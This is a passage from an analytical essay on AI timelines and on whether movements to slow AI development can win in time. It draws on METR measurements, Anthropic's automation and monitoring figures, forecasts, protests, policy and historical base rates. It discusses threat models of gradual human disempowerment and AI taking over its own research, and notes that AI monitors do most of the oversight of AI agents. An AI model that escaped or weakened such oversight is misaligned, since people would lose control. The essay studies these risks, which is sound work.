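The paper gives no dates. It describes pressures and their direction, and it calls the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible" without saying when it becomes so. In one illustrative model in the paper, wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. If that is right, good wages in the early years would not be evidence that people were keeping their influence.

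The comparison with oil states is the best evidence for the argument, but it is mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so existing institutions may survive after the need that produced them is gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps advancing without interruption while people are losing influence. A society in that much trouble might stop funding data centers, which would delay or halt the process.

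Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to measure how far work and decisions have passed to AI, including the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount AI spends without supervision. Existing measurements mostly cover what AI can do and how many people use it.

### Capability and its rate of growth

The best-known measure of AI capability is the time horizon, from the Berkeley nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to the human time. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with a two-hour horizon is expected to succeed at half of the tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster.

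METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4, a 2023 model, and five hours and 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. The margin of error for Opus 4.5 runs from under three hours to over 12. By May 2026 the test was apparently too easy to measure the newest models accurately. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

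The doubling time depends on which models are included. It matters a great deal for forecasts, because the time needed to reach a longer horizon is

time needed = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Going from 16 hours to 160, about a month of full-time work, takes 3.3 doublings.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Time from 16 hours to 160 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 196 days | 21 months |
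| 2023 | 131 days | 14 months |
| 2024 | 89 days | 10 months |

METR says even an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs. The test tasks are self-contained and a computer can grade them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are harder to score. The professionals who set the human times were also new to each task's context, like a new hire. Someone who knew the project would often be faster, so the same agent would have a shorter horizon measured against that person. METR had also timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

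AI progress has probably sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI's help with the research.

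*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives an estimate of 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed, which falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR had little to gain from exaggerating it, however. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

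### How much work AI already does

Official statistics show fast growth in AI use from a low base. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, found that 8% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 571 uses of AI at 11 federal agencies in 2023 and 1,110 in 2024. A translation tool counts the same as a system that decides benefit claims in both sets of figures, so they measure how widely AI is used but give almost no information about how much authority it has to make decisions.

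Spending on AI is a rougher guide but more up to date. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Some of that growth comes from existing customers using AI more heavily, which a count of firms using AI would miss.

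AI has taken over far more of programming than of other work. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with signs of AI agent use more than doubled after late 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review then became the company's bottleneck. Anthropic reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September. A company limited by human review can review less or accept slower work, which is the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

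The most detailed measure of delegation also comes from Anthropic. In September, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described how the company tracks AI's part in its own research. In *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, Campbell (2026) reported that, according to the company, Claude led 26% of that work in August. The share had been under 1% in February.

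*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains how Anthropic measured AI's role in its research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its work records, internal messages and other documents for July, and sorted them into a tree with 378 lowest-level categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated AI's role on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, AI does most of a task from general instructions while people only supervise. Claude did none of the measured tasks fully autonomously, but more than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration between people and AI.

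Claude was grading its own contribution, so the result would be inflated if it overrates AI's role. The rise since February is harder to dismiss than the level, because a constant bias would affect both months. The share of tasks also doesn't show who made the important choices. A researcher who spends an hour deciding which experiment to run may matter more than an agent that then works on it for a week.

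The same release comes closer to measuring authority. In August, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. Other software flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers. So most of the checking of AI at Anthropic has also passed to AI. People can still stop the agents, so this delegation looks reversible for now.

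Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks AI's contribution must be larger than the doubled pace suggests. Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment. Better methods are only one source of progress, because companies also add computing power. To double the overall pace through methods alone, researchers would have to improve them perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods in turn takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, then

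speed of discovery ∝ √(labor × computing power)

If computing power stays the same, making discovery two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labor. Cotra raises this estimate to about ten times as much because the easy discoveries run out sooner, and notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain.

The tenfold figure is hard to reconcile with the automation ratings. If people and AI shared 90% of the work, measured by the time it used to take, and AI made all of that shared work instantaneous, the remaining 10% would still take as long as before. The whole could then go at most ten times as fast. People still spend time on the shared work, so the true gain is well below tenfold unless AI also speeds up the remaining 10% or improves the quality of research as well as its speed.

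### Forecasts of a few years

The best-known forecast of a fast transition is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues. In its scenario, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027 and then improves itself to superintelligence within the year. The group considered 2027 the most likely single year for the milestone, but thought it would more likely than not come later.

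Its members have revised their dates in both directions. In February 2026, they estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and they later raised the figure to about 75%. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Two reasons were METR's shorter doubling time for AI time horizons and a reduction, from three years to one, in the horizon such an AI was thought to need. By August, the three were looking for a measure to replace the time horizon, because nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

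METR's report on Anthropic then led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues to move their forecasts much further. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, they say that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

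They calculate that AI alone now makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. This is about what METR's figures imply if AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

speedup due to AI = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7

The same formula gives only 1.3 with the lower estimate of 1.4, which includes other companies' models. Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most gave a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. The methods rely heavily on the same few figures from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

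Projections from the 26% figure depend on the curve assumed. A straight line from 1% in February through 26% in August reaches half of Anthropic's research in February 2027. An S-shaped curve through the same two points, the usual form for the spread of a technology, reaches half in October 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's fuller data and expected Claude to lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

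Recent experience favors people who predicted rapid AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions. AI experts also underestimated it, while the heads of AI companies overestimated it only slightly. But most of these predictions were about capability, and people who predicted that accurately may still be wrong about how quickly hospitals or tax offices will change.

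### Forecasts of decades

Surveys of AI researchers have given much later dates, though the largest predates most of this progress. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Their combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet the change of wording moved the answer by 69 years. The first date was also 13 years earlier than in a similar survey in 2022. These differences suggest that the researchers had no settled view of the date.

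Both questions were about feasibility rather than adoption, which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider the slow part. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish inventing AI methods from making useful products and from the spread of those products, and they expect the large economic effects to take decades. They compare AI to electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had redesigned buildings and working routines around them, which took a generation or more. They argue that organizations and laws change no faster now, and that caution will slow AI most where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect people to stay in charge, with more and more jobs consisting of directing and checking AI.

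Programming has changed much faster than this. It may be the exception, since programmers can easily test AI's work and undo most mistakes, and the people who build AI are themselves programmers. Offices may also adopt AI faster than factories adopted electricity. A factory owner had to buy motors and rebuild, while an office can add an AI agent to computers it already has, and the agent may be able to do some of the reorganizing.

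Both sides could be right about the next few years, since AI could do nearly all the research at a few companies by 2028 while most hospitals and ministries worked much as they do today. They disagree more deeply about what would follow. Lifland and colleagues expect automated research to produce systems far beyond human ability soon afterwards, and the effects of such systems might not depend on how quickly ordinary institutions adopt them. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, slow adoption by those institutions would limit the effects of even very capable systems.

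The table counts each interval from December 2026. None of the forecasts dates the point at which delegation becomes hard to reverse.

| Source | Event | Interval | What it dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz | Claude leads Anthropic's research | About half a year | Use and some authority, in one company |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI can replace all of a company's AI researchers | Probably 1 to 13 months | Capability |
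| Lifland and colleagues | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance within 13 months | Capability |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 50% chance within 21 years | Capability |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms the economy | Decades | Use |
| Grace and colleagues | Machines can take over every occupation | 50% chance within 90 years | Capability |
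| Kulveit and colleagues | People lose influence over the economy and the state | No date | Authority and reversibility |

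## Whether past durations apply to AI

The movement to slow or regulate AI is less than four years old by most counts, and it has not won a binding limit on how fast companies develop AI. Compared with the movements for suffrage and abolition, it has barely begun. But if the shortest forecasts are right, about a year from now AI could take over the research that produces its successors, and a victory in 20 years would come too late to affect that.

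### Three starting dates

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. None of the leading companies agreed. That May, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded the protest group PauseAI in Utrecht, the Netherlands.

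The early protests were small. Two people attended the first protest by PauseAI's British branch, held outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2023, according to *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). A later protest over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro model drew about 60, according to *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*. In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence's *Where is the AI safety movement?* argued that there was still no AI movement, only scattered resistance to particular harms.

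Protests against AI grew in 2026. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) describes a London march early in the year as the biggest anti-AI protest ever. In September, tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI's British campaign within days, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and that AI researchers feared human extinction. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 1,000 people joined a PauseAI rally on November 21 and hundreds joined another group's London march on December 5. In the United States, a new organization called Humans First held more than 140 demonstrations against data centers in about 40 states on one Saturday, according to Techstrong.it.

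The table gives the months from each possible start.

| Clock starts | California's AI law, September 2025 | US executive order, June 2026 | Still waiting for a binding slowdown, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 30 | 39 | 45 |
| Founding of PauseAI, May 2023 | 28 | 37 | 43 |
| Mass protest, early 2026 | n/a | About 3 | About 9 |

The founding of PauseAI is most comparable to the founding of the suffrage associations and the NAACP. The last row is closer to how NAVCO dates campaigns.

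These protesters want different things. PauseAI wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. Pull The Plug asks for democratic oversight and regulation, and also objects to misinformation, surveillance and environmental damage, on its page for the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*. Many opponents of data centers worry about water and electricity. Blocking a data center may give a town's residents everything they asked for while doing almost nothing to bring about the halt PauseAI wants.

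### What governments have done

| Date | Policy | Main effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the AI Act | None yet |
| August 2024 | AI Act enters into force | Duties begin in stages |
| 2025 | SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York | Developers must disclose safety procedures and report serious incidents |
| Early 2026 | SB 315 in Illinois | Similar transparency duties |
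| June 2026 | US executive order | Voluntary government access to top models before release |
| August 2026 | Commission gains enforcement powers over general-purpose models | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| September 2026 | White House accord with six AI companies | Voluntary controls and audits |

The AI Act took a little over three years from proposal to law, and more than five to reach enforcement. The Commission proposed it almost two years before the pause letter, so the present movement cannot have prompted the proposal. Negotiators later added the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Campaigners may have influenced those rules, but the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would probably have put them on the agenda anyway.

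The three state laws are the best candidates for a movement victory, but a large company, Anthropic, shares the credit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company helped pass all three, and that transparency was the most that safety advocates thought possible at the time. Advocates who wanted disclosure first can therefore claim a policy success in about two and a half years, but PauseAI can't, because requiring companies to describe their safety procedures is not a substantial part of a pause.

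The American federal measures seem to have followed an unexpected technical advance. On April 7, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for almost two decades. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this pushed the Trump administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. Lawfare noted in October that the June order disclaimed any licensing requirement. In June, however, the government also used export controls to make Anthropic suspend two models for several weeks.

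The September accord asks for internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, says the terms tell companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Nobody can enforce the accord yet. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. If it does, the accord could become the first federal policy to give the movement something close to what it wants.

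### Pressure from inside the industry

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signers did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of slowing down later.

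Amodei signed it and has since gone further. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower improvement in AI's capabilities and estimated that even an extra year or two, if companies spent it on safety research, could greatly reduce the risk. The next essay, which Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, dates to November 30, outlines a possible law. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes five elements:

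- mandatory risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a slower pace for the most advanced AI generally

Amodei still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about safety from them. Terry reports that people outside Anthropic responded coldly to the new proposals.

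Executives and well-paid engineers already have power, so they are not a movement in the sociologists' sense. They are more like the manufacturers who proposed factory inspectors in 1833 to restrain their competitors, since AI companies say none of them can slow down alone. The inspectors proved valuable, so self-interest is not enough reason to dismiss the companies' proposals. But the ten-hours movement had already made some kind of law unavoidable, which the AI movement has not yet done.

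### A borrowed rate

The ten American victories that Foster and colleagues studied took a median of 20.5 years. If a movement had the same chance of winning every year and that median wait, then

chance of a win within t years = 1 − 0.5^(t ÷ 20.5)

The table compares the result with two other rates.

| Rate borrowed from | Within 3 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
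| Ten American victories | 10% | 16% | 29% |
| The same, if as many movements waited equally long and had not won | 5% | 8% | 16% |
| Nonviolent campaigns against governments | 51% | n/a | n/a |

The first row is too optimistic because the sample contains only movements that succeeded. If as many other movements had waited equally long without success, the hazard would be half as high, which gives the second row.

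The constant hazard also doesn't fit the ten cases well. As Foster and colleagues count them, none won before its eleventh year. If each really had a 29% chance of winning within ten years, all ten would fail to do so only about 3% of the time:

0.71¹⁰ ≈ 3%

Some of the dates are disputable, but most of the ten movements clearly needed a long time to build up. A movement in its fourth year may have less than a 10% chance of winning in the next three years.

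Using the campaigns against governments as a guide leads to the opposite error. At their success rate, the AI movement would have an even chance of succeeding by early 2029, counting from the marches of early 2026. That estimate is surely too high, because removing a ruler is a simpler demand than regulating an industry, and many of those campaigns drew crowds hundreds of times larger than the London marches.

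The 98 Washington issues may be the closest match to AI, since officials and lobbyists are already working on it. Policy changed significantly on 28% of those issues within four years, though not always in the direction a movement would have wanted.

Any single rate also averages quiet years with years of crisis. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a win is 3% in an ordinary year and 30% in the year after a grave AI incident. Over three years, a movement would then have a 9% chance of winning with no incident and a 34% chance with one. This pattern follows from the theories of sudden change, so a movement's chances over the next few years depend heavily on events whose timing nobody controls.

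### A model with a four-year delay

A contributor to the web forum LessWrong built a simulation in 2026 that sets the growing power of AI companies against society's response. The companies' power rises with their technical lead, their market share and the value of the work their systems take over. The response has two stages. People become aware of the problem about 1.5 years after unemployment becomes visible, and policy follows about 2.5 years after that. Meanwhile the companies spend more on lobbying, which weakens whatever laws pass:

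effective response = policy strength × (1 − elite capture)

If policy reached 60% of full strength but lobbying cancelled nine-tenths of it, the effective response would be 6% of full strength. In all of the model's scenarios, the effective response is below 8% when the crisis arrives, defined as the point where AI companies hold 60% of power. In these scenarios the crisis comes in 2031, 2038 or 2041, depending on how fast AI displaces workers. In the base case, the window for effective action closes around 2027.

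The two delays total four years, and subtracting them from the earliest crisis date gives 2027, the same year as the simulation. The simulation involves more than this subtraction, but the match shows how much its result depends on the delays and the speed of job losses. In the slowest scenario, the same subtraction gives 2037.

The two delays have weak support. The author attributes the first to people's slowness in recognizing their own misfortune as part of a wider crisis, and picks 1.5 years from a range of one to three. The second, political delay is 2.5 years in the model, but both laws the author cites for it took longer. The European Union's data protection regulation took four years, and the Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, took six from the start of public pressure. Using their five-year average in the same calculation would move the closing date from 2027 to about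 mid-2024. Elsewhere the post gives the political delay as two to four years and as three to five.

The model's weakest assumption is a fixed delay between public awareness and law. A law may come within months or take decades, depending largely on who holds office and whether a proposal is ready. The British ban on women and young children working underground and the American drug safety law of 1938 each came within about a year of the revelations that prompted them, but the British abolitionists waited 15 years for a law after their 1792 petition drive.

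The model makes awareness depend on unemployment, but the surge of support in September followed hacking incidents and warnings of extinction. If other shocks can alert people, the first delay could be much shorter than 1.5 years. The author would not be surprised if the dates were wrong by three to five years, so the window could have closed already or stay open until 2032. The model is more useful for its account of how lobbying could weaken a law after it passes than for its dates.

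### Whether people will still have leverage

Many past movements could stop work, as strikers did in 1934 and Hollywood writers and actors did in 2023 over pay and the use of AI. Protests by Google's employees also led the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI in drone warfare. If AI can do most jobs, employers will have less to fear from a strike.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, applied this argument to protest in an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025. People without work could still protest, and would have more time for it. But governments tolerate disruption partly because most people have jobs to go to. If 30% or 40% of the population could block roads all day, Duvenaud expects governments would restrict protest to survive.

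Several movements won without withholding much labor, which partly answers the concern that people will lose leverage if AI replaces their work. British abolitionists relied on petitions and election pledges, and the Anti-Saloon League relied on a small bloc of disciplined voters. A vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Duvenaud responds that voters may elect politicians who promise to keep people in charge, but competition with other countries may then prevent those politicians from doing so. That is possible, but it describes a later stage. In 2026, most people still have jobs and elections can still remove governments.

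The people with the most leverage now may be the first to lose it. A strike by a few thousand AI researchers could delay the most advanced systems more than almost any march. But AI research is among the kinds of work that AI is taking over fastest, so the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" could probably do more by refusing to work in 2026 than in 2028.

The LessWrong author knows of no case in which people checked concentrated power after losing most of their economic leverage. Enslaved people in the British colonies helped bring about emancipation even though they had no vote and could not legally strike. But they did so partly by rebelling, and planters still depended on their work, so the example doesn't show what people could achieve once nobody needed their labor.

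### Officials who act without a crowd

Governments have acted on AI without waiting for a mass movement. About two months after Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do, American officials were restricting individual models. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), officials urged AI companies to agree immediately on a common pace of development that third parties could verify. Louise Haigh, deputy to the British prime minister, said the same month that the government needed to heed warnings from the technology's developers.

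The best reason to think the past durations are too long for AI is that suffragists and abolitionists spent much of their wait without a government on their side. When a president or prime minister took up a cause, as Lord Grenville did in 1807, reform could pass quickly.

But officials who act quickly on their own can reverse themselves just as quickly. The administration restored Anthropic's models within weeks, and Nolan describes its restrictions as having few rules and little transparency. Governments also have strong reasons not to slow the whole industry. Axios estimated in July that about 40% of the American stock market depended on expectations about AI, and American officials fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. Stopping one dangerous model is a much smaller concession than slowing all of them, so a government's speed in stopping one is limited evidence of how quickly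 it would slow the industry.

### Early laws and later ones

Legislatures can strengthen weak laws later, as Parliament did with the factory acts. Amodei made a similar argument for AI transparency laws, expecting companies' disclosures to provide the evidence for stricter rules.

The factory example is less encouraging about speed, since paid inspectors came 31 years after the first act. AI laws already show some of the same weaknesses. The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents, but *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, from the Institute for Law & AI, describes uncertainty about which incidents the duty covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that how California implements SB 53 will affect AI policy well beyond the state.

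A later law can also cancel an earlier one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation covered preemption, under which federal law would override state law, in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would do the testing. If Congress adopted preemption before anyone had worked out the measurement and testing, the movement could lose its state laws and get little in return. The Anti-Saloon League did not face this problem, because Congress had no plan to replace local bans with something weaker.

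### Concern without agreement

*The People vs. AI* (Chow and Booth, 2026) reports that many Americans already worry about what AI will do to creativity, relationships and the spread of false information, and describes almost 200 activists from both parties gathering in Virginia to oppose data centers. In 2025 more than 50,000 people signed an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The early abolitionists and suffragists had to spend years creating this kind of concern, so the AI movement may be able to skip part of the usual wait.

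However, broad concern doesn't always give politicians a reason to act. Congress often goes against majority opinion, and the public's sense of urgency about civil rights in 1963 faded almost as fast as it had grown. Attendance at AI protests is also uneven. Two days after the September protest at Downing Street, about two dozen people came to a rally in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

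Violence could turn some of this concern against the movement. In April 2026 someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. PauseAI condemned the attack and said the suspect had never been a member, but Wasow's work on the 1960s suggests that violence can shift attention from a movement's cause to public order.

### Different deadlines for different demands

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI will take decades to transform the economy, the historical durations are much less alarming. A movement with the same chance of winning each year is much more likely to succeed within decades than within a few years.

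| Time available | Chance of a win, with a median wait of 20.5 years |
| --- | --- |
| 13 months | 4% |
| 5 years | 16% |
| 20 years | 49% |
| 30 years | 64% |

The forecast therefore matters more than whether the median wait is 15 or 25 years. Those medians give a 5% and a 3% chance of winning policy change within 13 months.

Even if AI is adopted slowly, some demands would have less time than others. A union that wants a say in how hospitals use AI may have decades, because hospitals change slowly and could reverse many of their early decisions. A group that wants to stop the automation of AI research has to win before a few companies finish it, however slowly hospitals adopt AI. The durations of past movements are a reasonable starting point for the union, but for the second group they mostly show that winning in time would be unusual.
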